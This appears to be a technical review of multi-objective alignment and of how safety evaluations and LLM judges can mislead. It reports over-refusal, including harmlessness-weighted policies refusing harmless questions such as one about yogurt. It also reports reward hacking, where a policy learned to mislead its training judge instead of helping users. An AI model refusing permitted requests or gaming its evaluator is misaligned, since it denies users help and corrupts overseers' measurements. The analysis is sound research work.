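| Model | Revision more helpful (%) | Revision less helpful (%) | Equally harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.1 | 3.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 11.8 | 100.0 |
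| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.7 | 18.2 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0 | 37.2 | 99.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 52.6 | 30.4 | 99.7 |
| Phi-4 | 50.3 | 20.6 | 99.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.2 | 96.9 |

Six of the seven models gave more helpful answers with almost no change in judged harm, so they were already capable of better answers than their first ones. Mistral 7B did worse and mostly repeated its original response pattern. Results were similar on a second set of prompts, though Mistral 24B's gain was small and not statistically significant.

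The harmlessness column is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Simply telling the models to assume good intentions also produced ties in at least 96.9% of cases on these prompts, so the test had little chance of detecting a loss of safety. The judge agreed with the majority of human raters on only 81.6% of harmlessness comparisons, in a sample of 50. *SHARD* also has the model assume that the user means well, which a developer can't know about a dual-use request.

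Reward models provide evidence of a deeper conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models from six small language models, using helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The models trained on both often did worse than the specialists trained on only one. To measure the loss, the researchers took the test items that at least one specialist got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right. This "retention" averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks.

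Those figures probably exaggerate the conflict. If the mixed model's correct answers were unrelated to the specialists', retention would equal the mixed model's accuracy. On one test of whether answers stay on topic, retention was 0.25 and the mixed model's accuracy was 19%, so the low retention mostly reflects a task that was too hard for these models. Averaging the paper's accuracies over all 17 helpfulness tasks gives 50.35% for the mixed models and 51.29% for the helpfulness specialists. By that measure, adding the harmlessness data lowered helpfulness by less than one percentage point.

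The experiments on individual neurons are more persuasive. The researchers identified the most active tenth of neurons for each objective and found that nearly half of them were shared. Copying the shared neurons' activity from a helpfulness specialist into a mixed model shifted its preferences in one direction, and copying it from a harmlessness specialist shifted them in the other, so the two objectives do compete inside these models. But the models are small, and Anthropic's 2022 experiments found that larger ones suffered less from mixing the data. The training data is also Anthropic's 2022 set, whose labels tended to treat evasive replies like "I can't answer that" as the ideal harmless response, which makes a conflict with helpfulness hard for a reward model to avoid.

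Neither larger models nor better labels would remove the conflict for every dual-use request. Suppose a question about laboratory methods has four possible responses:

| Response | Value to a legitimate user | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 2 | 0 |
| General overview | 5 | 1 |
| Full protocol | 10 | 8 |

The refusal with alternatives dominates the bare refusal. None of the remaining three dominates another, because the researcher and the attacker both want the details in the full protocol. The best choice among them depends on how many askers mean harm and how much damage they could do, which can't be determined from the wording of the question. Safe-completion training can move a model from the first row to the second or third, but it doesn't settle the choice between the third and fourth.

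GPT-5's response to the pyrotechnics question is a real example. The model declined to give the numbers and recommended manufacturers' data sheets, professional standards and a licensed technician. That is a reasonable answer to a stranger, but a qualified technician would have found o3's full answer more useful. OpenAI's helpfulness axis can't measure this loss if the grader labels the full answer unsafe, because that answer then gets no helpfulness score to compare with GPT-5's.

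OpenAI allowed its models to give general answers to some requests they used to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead aims to preserve which requests a model refuses while steering its responses towards explanations and constructive alternatives. That approach could make most refusals better for the user, but it doesn't settle which requests a model should refuse.

### Severity, rare failures and who is harmed

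A safety axis that counts unsafe responses gives a rude joke the same weight as a weapon recipe. If 2% of model A's responses are unsafe and all of those are severe, while 5% of model B's are unsafe and a tenth of those are severe, A looks safer on the plot but produces four times as many severe responses.

Yuan and colleagues therefore also graded severity. Among unsafe responses to the biological-risk prompts, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's carried a moderate or high risk of harm. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer overall on these prompts, so its severe failures were rarer. The lower share alone wouldn't prove this, because extra mild failures would also lower it. The human ratings don't have this problem because they cover all responses. In the controlled comparison, the share that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third.

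The severity results also qualify the claim that safety improved or stayed the same. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. The paper argues that the extra failures were probably mild. That would fit the product reward, which can be higher for a useful answer with a small violation than for a perfectly safe refusal.

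Averages are even less informative about rare disasters. OpenAI's main test produced about 36,000 responses per model. If none of them showed a given kind of catastrophic failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 12,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 83 failures per million similar requests. The uncertainty is actually greater, because four responses to the same prompt are not independent. Elo scores don't reveal such failures either, since a model that wins 60% of ordinary comparisons still wins about 60% if it gives a disastrous answer once in 1,000 turns.

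The reward used in training can have the same limitation. Bai and colleagues used the preference score directly as the reward, but wrote that there was "no good reason" for this and that penalizing bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs.

The two axes also concern different people, since over-refusal leaves the user who asked without help, while a harmful answer may hurt someone who never used the model. *SHARD* makes this distinction in its guidelines. Following John Stuart Mill, it restricts information only to prevent concrete harm to others. For possible self-harm it follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who would intervene only to make sure that a decision is informed and voluntary. But its evaluation has a judge pick the more harmful response, without separating harm to the user from harm to others.

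The overall result depends on the mix of requests in the sample. More than half of OpenAI's prompts concerned illicit behaviour, so an improvement there could outweigh a decline in a smaller category, such as requests for private information about other people. That improvement would not help the people whose addresses the model disclosed.

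## Frontiers between several reward models

Safe-completion training fixes one trade-off between helpfulness and safety for every user, although users may want different ones. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma et al., 2024) gives the example of children, who need an extremely safe assistant, and chemists, who already know the hazards and want detailed answers. It also shows that training on pooled preferences can produce a model that suits nobody. If half of the labellers care only about helpfulness and half only about harmlessness, RLHF in effect optimizes an equal mix of the two.

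Some methods aim to produce a whole frontier, so that each user can pick a point on it. They use a separate reward model for each objective, and each axis of the plot shows the average score from one of these models.

### From preference weights to a model

The user's preference takes the form of weights that add up to one, such as 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness. The most direct method, multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), trains a policy on the weighted sum of the rewards:

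r(x,y) = w₁·r₁(x,y) + w₂·r₂(x,y)

Each choice of reward weights needs its own training run, so a frontier with 11 points requires training and storing 11 models.

Rewarded Soups needs only one run per objective. It trains one model on each reward alone and then averages their parameters, using the user's weights:

θ(w) = w₁·θ₁ + w₂·θ₂

This is the same kind of model averaging that reduced the alignment tax, but it blends models trained on different rewards instead of the models from before and after RLHF. Choosing a new trade-off again requires no further training. However, training never optimizes the blended models directly, so their quality depends on how the rewards change along the line between the two sets of parameters. A later variant, Bone Soups, trains each model on an unequal mixture of the rewards, such as one with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and adjusts the averaging to match.

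Rewards-in-Context (RiC) uses a single model and no reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. Developers score each training response with every reward model, write the scores into the prompt, and fine-tune the model to produce that response. When the model is used, the prompt instead contains target scores calculated from the user's weights. With two objectives, a weight of 0.5 or more sets the target to the highest score on that objective, and a smaller weight sets a proportionally lower target. If both rewards range from −2 to 3, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give targets of 3 and 0. Equal weights give a target of 3 on both, which may be impossible to reach.

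The effect of a weight in a weighted sum also depends on the scale of the reward it multiplies. Suppose harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 3 and helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With weights of 0.5 each, an improvement of one standard deviation adds 1.5 to the sum for harmlessness but 0.25 for helpfulness, so training mostly optimizes harmlessness. *APEX* (2026), which trains an image generator on four rewards, calls this "variance hijacking" and standardizes each reward before adding them.

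### What a weighted sum can miss

A result on these frontiers may not be the best choice at any weights, just as a result on a reward-KL frontier may not be the best choice at any penalty. For example, three policies could have rewards of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). With weights that sum to 1, the balanced policy always has a weighted sum of 4, while at least one of the other two has 5 or more, so training on a weighted sum would never select the balanced policy.

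Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. Maximizing a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line outward across the plot until it touches the last attainable point, with the weights setting the line's slope. If the frontier is non-convex, meaning that part of it curves inward, the line misses that part.

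Zhong and colleagues prove that the dents in the frontier disappear if policies can be mixed at random. Flipping a coin for each prompt to choose between the two extreme policies gives average rewards of (5, 5), which dominate (4, 4). If the model can represent every such mixture, each point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the rewards. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) calls this an idealization for any single model. A mixture may also be a poor substitute for a balanced policy, because a model that refuses half of its prompts and answers the other half recklessly can have balanced average rewards even though none of its answers is balanced.

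Evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points, even on a frontier without dents. If the frontier is a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), any weight above 0.5 on the first reward selects (10, 0) and any weight below 0.5 selects (0, 10), so a sweep finds only the two ends. A KL penalty makes the change more gradual. For example, if two responses have rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy with β = 0.2 gives the first response a probability of 73% at weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and 88% at 0.7 and 0.3.

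To avoid relying on fixed weights, Lu and colleagues change the rewards during training. One of their methods multiplies all the rewards by a larger factor whenever the latest checkpoint has extended the frontier. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly, using three training algorithms and three sets of weights. When scores were averaged over each frontier, this method beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons, and neither approach won on all three in the other five.

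That is modest support, and the GRPO results are hard to interpret. Standard GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, so a factor common to all the rewards in a group cancels out. Averaging over a frontier is also a questionable way to score it, since adding an extreme point can extend the frontier and lower the average.

### MAESTRO

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, trains a single model whose prompt gives the weights, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and then describes each objective. During PPO training, the reward for each response is the sum of the objectives' rewards, weighted as the prompt specifies. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model lists species if all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about laws and licences at equal weights, and refuses if all the weight is on harmlessness.

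The title's question is which weights to use during training. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Lee and colleagues compared three fixed ways of drawing them at random. Drawing mostly balanced weights gave the best of the three frontiers for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution as training proceeds. At each step it draws weights for eight prompts, scores the model's responses, and shifts the distribution toward weights that produced low scores. It then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution. The objective is

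max over θ, min over α of E[ w · J(θ,w) ], with w drawn from Dir(α)

J(θ,w) is the list of model θ's average rewards at weights w. Dir(α) is the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that add up to one, and α controls whether balanced or extreme weights are more likely.

A low weighted score doesn't always mean the model needs more training at those weights. If a perfect model's frontier runs through (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10), its weighted score is 10 at either extreme and 7 at equal weights. MAESTRO would concentrate training on balanced weights even though the model can't improve there. Lee and colleagues do observe much lower scores near the middle than at the extremes. But the adaptive version matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives, so the adaptation seems to help in practice.

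The main comparison used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and tested 11 weightings of each pair of objectives. The table gives the hypervolume averaged over five training seeds. For two objectives, hypervolume is the area between the frontier and a reference point below it. The two pairs that include helpfulness use BeaverTails, and the summarization pair uses Reddit posts. Training time is for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair only.

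| Method | Harmless–helpful | Humour–helpful | Summary–faithful | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.478 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.470 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.923 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.790 | 20.37 |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.321 | 20.12 |
| MORLHF | – | – | – | 101.94 |

On the BeaverTails pairs, MAESTRO leads Bone Soups by 12% and 27%, far more than the variation between seeds. On summarization the two are tied, since the gap of 0.008 is well within MAESTRO's standard deviation of 0.111. The comparison gives no hypervolume for MORLHF, so the claim that MAESTRO matches or exceeds it is based on the plotted frontiers. Training times differ mostly because the methods need different numbers of runs. MORLHF's 11 runs and Rewarded Soups' two runs both average 9.27 GPU-hours per run, and MAESTRO takes about as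 long as one of these runs.

Hypervolume does not measure whether users get the trade-off they ask for. A model that became more harmless when the user asked for helpfulness, and vice versa, could have the same hypervolume as one that followed the request. Lee and colleagues therefore also report the average weighted reward at the requested weights. MAESTRO scores highest on this measure for both BeaverTails pairs. For summarization, it comes third with 0.604, while Panacea comes first with 0.670 despite having the smallest hypervolume.

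Papers also disagree about the older methods. Panacea is a single model that takes the user's weights through the small matrices that fine-tuning adds to each layer. When Zhong and colleagues tested it on BeaverTails with Llama 2, it had a hypervolume of 840 against 519 for Rewarded Soups, but in the table above Rewarded Soups is ahead. The two comparisons used different reward models, and tuning may also have affected the results. Lee and colleagues reimplemented Panacea and tried learning rates up to 0.0001, whereas the original experiments used 0.002. Mukherjee and colleagues left Rewarded Soups out of their experiments, saying that RiC outperforms it, but Lee and colleagues found the opposite on both BeaverTails pairs.

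### Scores from held-out reward models

The hypervolumes in the table were computed with the reward models used in training, so they measure proxy rewards. To check them, Lee and colleagues rescored the existing responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still had the outermost frontier on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, but RiC's fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. They attribute this to RiC learning to reproduce the scores of particular reward models rather than the qualities those scores stand for. That is plausible, but RiC already had the smallest hypervolume for this pair of objectives on BeaverTails, so it was not a strong method there before the rescoring.

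The re-scoring also revealed a fault in the training reward model for harmlessness. On HH-RLHF, policies with most of the weight on harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model rewarded these refusals, but the held-out model penalized them, so the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's frontier got worse on both axes. Part of the apparent sacrifice of helpfulness for harmlessness was over-refusal. The training reward model was fitted to Anthropic's 2022 harmlessness labels, which tended to favour evasive replies.

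Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. But for the same reason, BeaverTails can't show whether a model also refuses harmless questions. The HH-RLHF result is therefore more informative about how the model would treat ordinary users, though it is harder to use for ranking methods.

A single held-out reward model may not be enough. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an image generator using only CLIP as the reward model, which scores how well an image matches its caption. It also tracked the generator's scores on three other reward models, which predict human preferences with varying accuracy.

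| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences (%) | Change in score after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | 60.3 | +7.3 |
| ICT | 87.6 | +6.2 |
| HPS | 72.9 | −2.8 |
| HP | 88.5 | −4.4 |

Although ICT and HP are almost equally accurate, a researcher who had re-scored the images with ICT alone would have concluded that the improvement from training was real, while one who had used HP alone would have concluded that it wasn't.

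Ba and colleagues also object to average scores. Suppose one image gains 3 points on reward A and loses 1 on reward B, while another loses 1 on A and gains 3 on B. The average for each reward rises by 1, although neither image is better on both. They instead use the joint domination rate, the share of samples that beat the baseline's on every reward. Their method scored 48.0% with two rewards and 17.1% with four.

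### Do the objectives conflict?

A frontier between two objectives is interesting only if improving one makes the other harder to improve. Lee and colleagues tested this without training any of the methods they compared. They sampled responses from the fine-tuned starting model and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way. Unrelated scores would agree 50% of the time.

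The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on which of two responses was better only 26% of the time on both dialogue datasets. For humour and helpfulness, agreement was 36% on BeaverTails and 38% on HH-RLHF. For summary quality and faithfulness to the original post, it was about 44%, close to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the summarization task involves little trade-off, and many of the points on its plot are dominated by others.

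Replacing the reward model for summary quality with a different one gave an even clearer result. Agreement was again about 44%. MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every setting of the weights, and its frontier shrank to a single point. Even MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each setting, produced only a slight spread. A failure to follow the weights in the prompt therefore does not fully explain the short frontier.

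However, agreement near 50% does not guarantee a short frontier. Suppose the two rewards are normally distributed under the reference model, with standard deviations of 1 and correlation ρ. At a KL of 2 nats, the optimal policy for reward 1 alone raises reward 1 by 2 and changes reward 2 by 2ρ. The optimal policy for an equally weighted sum raises both by 2√((1+ρ)/2).

| Correlation between rewards | All weight on reward 1 | Equal weights |
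|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | +2.00 and −1.30 | +0.84 and +0.84 |
| −0.19 | +2.00 and −0.38 | +1.27 and +1.27 |
| 0 | +2.00 and 0 | +1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 | +2.00 and +2.00 | +2.00 and +2.00 |

The first two correlations are close to those Lee and colleagues measured between harmlessness and helpfulness and between the two summarization rewards. When rewards are unrelated, improving one does not lower the other, but a policy with limited KL still has to divide its changes between them. The frontier shrinks to a point only when the rewards always agree. The short summarization frontier must therefore have another cause, such as summaries that can approach the highest score on both rewards at once.

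The test also covers only the starting model's responses. Ba and colleagues point out that two rewards can often improve together while responses are poor, and conflict only near the frontier. A low agreement rate is good evidence of a conflict, but a rate near chance doesn't rule out a conflict that appears later in training.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume depends on the point from which it is measured. Suppose frontier A is the single point (4, 4), and frontier B consists of (1, 6) and (6, 1). From (0, 0), A covers 4 × 4 = 16. B covers two rectangles of area 6 that overlap in a square of area 1, so its total is 11. Moving the reference point down and to the left changes the result:

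| Reference point | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 16 | 11 |
| (−1.25, −1.25) | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| (−5, −5) | 81 | 96 |

Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−t, −t) increases each frontier's area by t² plus t times the sum of its best scores on the two axes. That sum is 8 for A and 12 for B. A distant reference point therefore favours frontiers with extreme results, and a close one favours balanced results. The reference point can't change how two frontiers rank if one covers the other, meaning that for every point on the inner frontier, the outer one has a point at least as good on both axes. The choice of reference point matters when neither covers the other, which is also when people are most likely to want a single number.

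Lee and colleagues set the reference point on each axis by taking the lowest score of any method at any weights and subtracting a tenth of the range of scores. With only A and B in the comparison, this gives (0.5, 0.5), and A leads by 12.25 to 5.25. Adding a method C whose only result is (−4, −4) increases the range on each axis to 10 and moves the reference point to (−5, −5), and B then leads by 96 to 81. Including C reverses the order of A and B even though C is worse than every other result on both axes.

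This probably didn't determine which method won on BeaverTails, where MAESTRO's plotted frontier is outermost for both pairs. But the sizes of its leads, 12% and 27%, depend on which weak methods were compared. The tie on summarization could easily become a small lead for either side.

Panacea, by Zhong and colleagues, measures hypervolume from a fixed reference point that every result dominates, but doesn't give the point's value. Panacea's hypervolume of 840 is 62% larger than Rewarded Soups' 519, but without the reference point, readers can't tell whether that is a large improvement.

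Mukherjee and colleagues rescale each objective to between 0 and 1 and measure the hypervolume from zero. They also train several policies at once to maximize the hypervolume. Each policy is rewarded for covering a large area and for not overlapping with the others, which spreads the policies along the frontier. The rescaling turns a score of −z into zero, where z is a constant that developers tune, so choosing z sets the reference point. By the arithmetic above, a larger z should push the policies further toward the extremes, so here the reference point can affect the models as well as their scores.

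For their final plots, they divide 200 test prompts into clusters, plot each policy's average rewards on each cluster as a separate point, and draw the frontier through the best points. A policy can reach the frontier by scoring well on one easy cluster, even if it does badly on the others, so the curve doesn't show a trade-off that any policy achieves over all the prompts.

*APEX* uses the untrained image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, as the reference point for its main results. The four rewards measure legible text, human preference, image quality and aesthetics. Each model contributes one point, so its hypervolume is the product of its improvements on the four rewards, after rescaling. The table compares the published figures with the same calculation with zero as the reference point.

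| Model | From the untrained model (× 10⁻⁵) | From zero |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on legible text only | 0 | 0.343 |
| Trained on human preference only | 1.11 | 0.312 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.41 | 0.358 |
| APEX | 4.49 | 0.385 |

APEX has 10.9 times the hypervolume of fixed weights when the reference point is the untrained model's scores, but only 1.08 times when the reference point is zero. Using zero also puts fixed weights ahead of the model trained on human preference alone, and moves the model trained on legible text from last place to third. That model's published hypervolume is zero because it scores slightly below the untrained model on image quality and aesthetics. In a separate analysis of ten checkpoints from each run, *APEX* uses scores from early in training as the reference point, and the method has 3.2 times the hypervolume of fixed weights.

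The untrained model is a more meaningful starting point than zero, since the aim is to improve on it. But multiplying four small improvements greatly magnifies the differences between models. *APEX* describes the 10.9-fold lead as Pareto dominance, but the model with fixed weights renders text more accurately, at 0.88 against 0.83, so neither model dominates the other.

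## What happens when the judge changes

Safety plots usually use a judge for at least one axis, a language model that classifies each response as harmful or harmless. Scoring with held-out reward models changed some of the multi-objective frontiers, and switching judges can likewise change a safety plot. Even with the same judge model, rewording its instructions or updating the software can change the plot.

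### Twelve wordings of one instruction

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified every answer as harmful or not under twelve prompts. All twelve defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. The prompts varied in whether the judge had to assess an answer claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether it was given an expert persona. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

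| Model | Lowest harmful rate (%) | Highest harmful rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |

Much of this movement came from rewordings that look trivial. DeepSeek V3's rate was 20.3% with the system prompt "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

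The rankings varied less than the rates. Zhang compared them using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The mean τ between wordings was 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs among the six models changed order between two wordings. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all twelve wordings, even though its rate varied the most.

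Copyright requests were the most sensitive category, with a swing of 39.6 points. Because they make up a quarter of HarmBench, that swing could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The six models' average rose by about 12 points, from 5.7% to 17.6%, so copyright may explain most of the increase. Whether a close paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful is open to interpretation. The swing for chemical and biological requests was only 4.3 points, but that is large relative to the category's average rate of 5.5%.

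### A reversal between two close models

GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swap ranks between two judge prompts that use the same persona and differ mainly in their instructions for assessing the answer.

| Wording | GLM-5 harmful (%) | Claude harmful (%) | Dominant model at equal helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim | 7.9 | 5.8 | Claude |
| Whole answer | 15.0 | 16.8 | GLM-5 |

Zhang did not measure helpfulness. If the two models were equally helpful, each would dominate the other under one wording. If GLM-5 were slightly more helpful, both would be on the frontier under the first wording, but only GLM-5 would be on it under the second.

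The reversal doesn't show that GLM-5 is safer. A gap of 1.8 points is about seven of the 400 requests, and its standard error would be about 2.6 points if the two sets of answers were independent. Claude had the lower rate under nine of the twelve wordings and GLM-5 under two, with one tie. Zhang also redrew the requests at random 1,000 times, and in 83.6% of the redraws at least two wordings gave different rankings of the pair. Two nearly equal models would produce a high percentage, since a redraw counts if even one of the twelve wordings differs from the rest.

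However, Claude had the lower rate under all six claim-by-claim wordings, by 2.1 to 7.2 points, while the models were never more than 1.8 points apart under the six whole-answer wordings. Zhang finds that surface wording moves the rates more than the method of assessment does. But the method seems to matter more for how these two models rank, because a stricter wording mostly raises both models' rates together.

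In a second experiment, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, and the mean τ fell to 0.74. Claude was the strictest of the three when the wording was the same, but differences in wording made GLM-5 look the strictest. GLM-5 gave an average harmful rate of 14.2%, against 7.9% for Claude and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. GLM-5 had received only the third version of each prompt, which generally raised Claude's rates too. Claude's published rates average 17.0% on GLM-5's prompts and 11.6% on MiniMax's.

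The main experiment has no human labels, so it can't show which wording is most accurate. It also used one answer per request, and Claude judged its own answers alongside the others. Zhang compared finished models from different companies, and nobody has tested the twelve wordings on a frontier of training methods. Two training methods applied to the same starting model may produce answers that are more alike, which could make their ranking steadier or just make the gap between them smaller.

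### Judges that keep their own definition of safety

Zhang's prompts changed the wording but kept the definition, whereas Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) changed the definition in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They gave 13 judges a safety policy to apply to requests that professional annotators had labelled by topic and severity. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, even neutral information on a sensitive topic counted as unsafe.

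On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, following the new policies would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the original one, so their accuracy on the original policy was no evidence that they had been following it.

The judges could follow such rules in other settings. Most made no mistakes when the policy declared only ball sports unsafe, although the Claude models and one other misjudged 15% to 45% of dangerous requests unrelated to sport. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered policies but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", and removed all mention of safety, the judges followed the policies more than twice as well. The most likely explanation is that safety training strongly shapes what a judge treats as unsafe, and the prompt does little to change that.

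These judges reacted weakly to changes that should have mattered, whereas Zhang's judge reacted strongly to irrelevant ones. The two results are compatible. Alloula and colleagues suggest that a prompt has more influence where a judge doesn't already lean firmly one way. That may be true of copyright, which accounted for most of the change in Zhang's results.

A developer may name an axis of a frontier plot after a policy it wrote for its own product, but actually plot compliance with whatever the judge learned in training. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour for safe-completion training. Another developer who did the same with an off-the-shelf judge would first need to check that the judge's verdicts change in the cases where the policy changed.

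### A leaderboard that charged for success

An evaluator can also have a bug. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) audited VLA-Arena, a leaderboard for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The leaderboard lists each model's success rate and average safety cost, and readers take a lower cost to mean a safer robot. Its evaluator is ordinary code, so its errors are easier to trace than a language model's.

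The defect was in a check called "Fall", which adds 10 units of cost for each object that has fallen. The check compared an object's pose with a stored starting pose, which was often wrong. In one group of tasks, the software stored a random orientation and then loaded a different starting scene. In another, the object files set the starting height about 7 centimetres too high, so an object at rest seemed to have dropped. The evaluator also added this cost only when the robot completed its task, so successful robots were often penalised for falls that hadn't happened.

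Jiang isolated the error by using a robot that never moves. The released evaluator still recorded falls in 86.7% of trials with teapots and in all 1,950 trials with objects in the second group. The current evaluator, from a revision in July 2026, recorded no falls in 5,720 trials.

Jiang then scored the same recorded runs of two models, π₀ and SmolVLA, with both versions.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Cost, released evaluator | Cost, current evaluator |
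|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 89.4 | 6.36 | 1.08 |
| SmolVLA | 36.0 | 3.92 | 15.30 |

On a plot of success against cost, neither model dominates under the released evaluator, because π₀ succeeds more often but SmolVLA has the lower cost. Under the current evaluator, π₀ dominates, even though the robots' movements are identical in both plots. Without the fall charge, the gap in cost under the released evaluator shrinks to 0.15 units, which is indistinguishable from zero, so π₀'s extra cost came from succeeding more often.

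The current evaluator counts an object as fallen only if it tilts by more than 30 degrees, and it checks failed runs as well as successful ones. The wrong starting poses are still in the code, but the new check doesn't use them. Jiang warns against treating the new order as the true safety ranking. In successful runs, the two models have nearly the same cost (0.39 and 0.36). Almost all of the difference comes from failed runs. SmolVLA fails more often, and its gripper touches obstacles more when it fails. Much of that contact did move an obstacle, but the new cost still depends heavily on how often a robot fails.

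The developers had labelled the revision a non-breaking bug fix, and old scores stayed on the leaderboard. The defective version makes the cost on one set of tasks exactly ten times the success rate, and Jiang found that 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries are consistent with that ratio. An entry could match by coincidence, so this is strong evidence about the leaderboard as a whole but doesn't prove that any single entry used the defective version.

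For language models, the counterpart of the motionless robot is a bare refusal to every test request. Developers can give these refusals to a safety judge, and if it calls any refusal harmful, something is wrong with the judge or its prompt.

### How a method can win over its judge

A method can also score well by matching the judge's preferences, even if nobody intends it. The most direct way is to train on the judge's verdicts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design similar to the 2022 overoptimization experiments. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and fine-tuned smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had the gold judge score the results.

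When the training judge scored responses immediately, the familiar pattern returned. Its score rose, and the gold judge's score eventually fell. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, both scores rose. But Liu and colleagues read a sample of one policy's responses and found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what users asked. A plot with the gold judge's score on one axis would make this look like real progress.

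The same responses also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of pairwise comparisons, this 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the harder general prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the general prompts, even after the benchmark's correction for style.

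Testing the judges on ordinary responses before training would not have shown which one would produce better policies. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet only training with the smaller judge produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Agreement on ordinary responses is weak evidence of agreement on responses that training has optimized for a judge's score.

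Milder versions of the overlap are common. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan and colleagues used one judge, Gemma 4, both to select the rewritten answers for fine-tuning and to score the fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's answers won 89.7% of helpfulness comparisons with its original ones. Some of that gain could come from a closer fit to Gemma 4's preferences, so Manoranjan and colleagues added two outside judges. These agreed with Gemma 4 on 91% to 92% of helpfulness verdicts for this model and on 74% to 92% across four models, so Gemma 4's preferences probably don't explain most of the gain. Agreement on harmlessness was higher, at 94% or more, but less informative because nearly every verdict was a tie. Two judges that each rate 98% of pairs as ties would agree about 96% of the time by chance.

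#### Family resemblance

Judges may also favour text from related models. In a comparison of medical answers from eight models, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge favoured its own answers, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. Such measurements are easy to get wrong, because a judge may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier work and instead compares a judge's scores with separate gold judgements.

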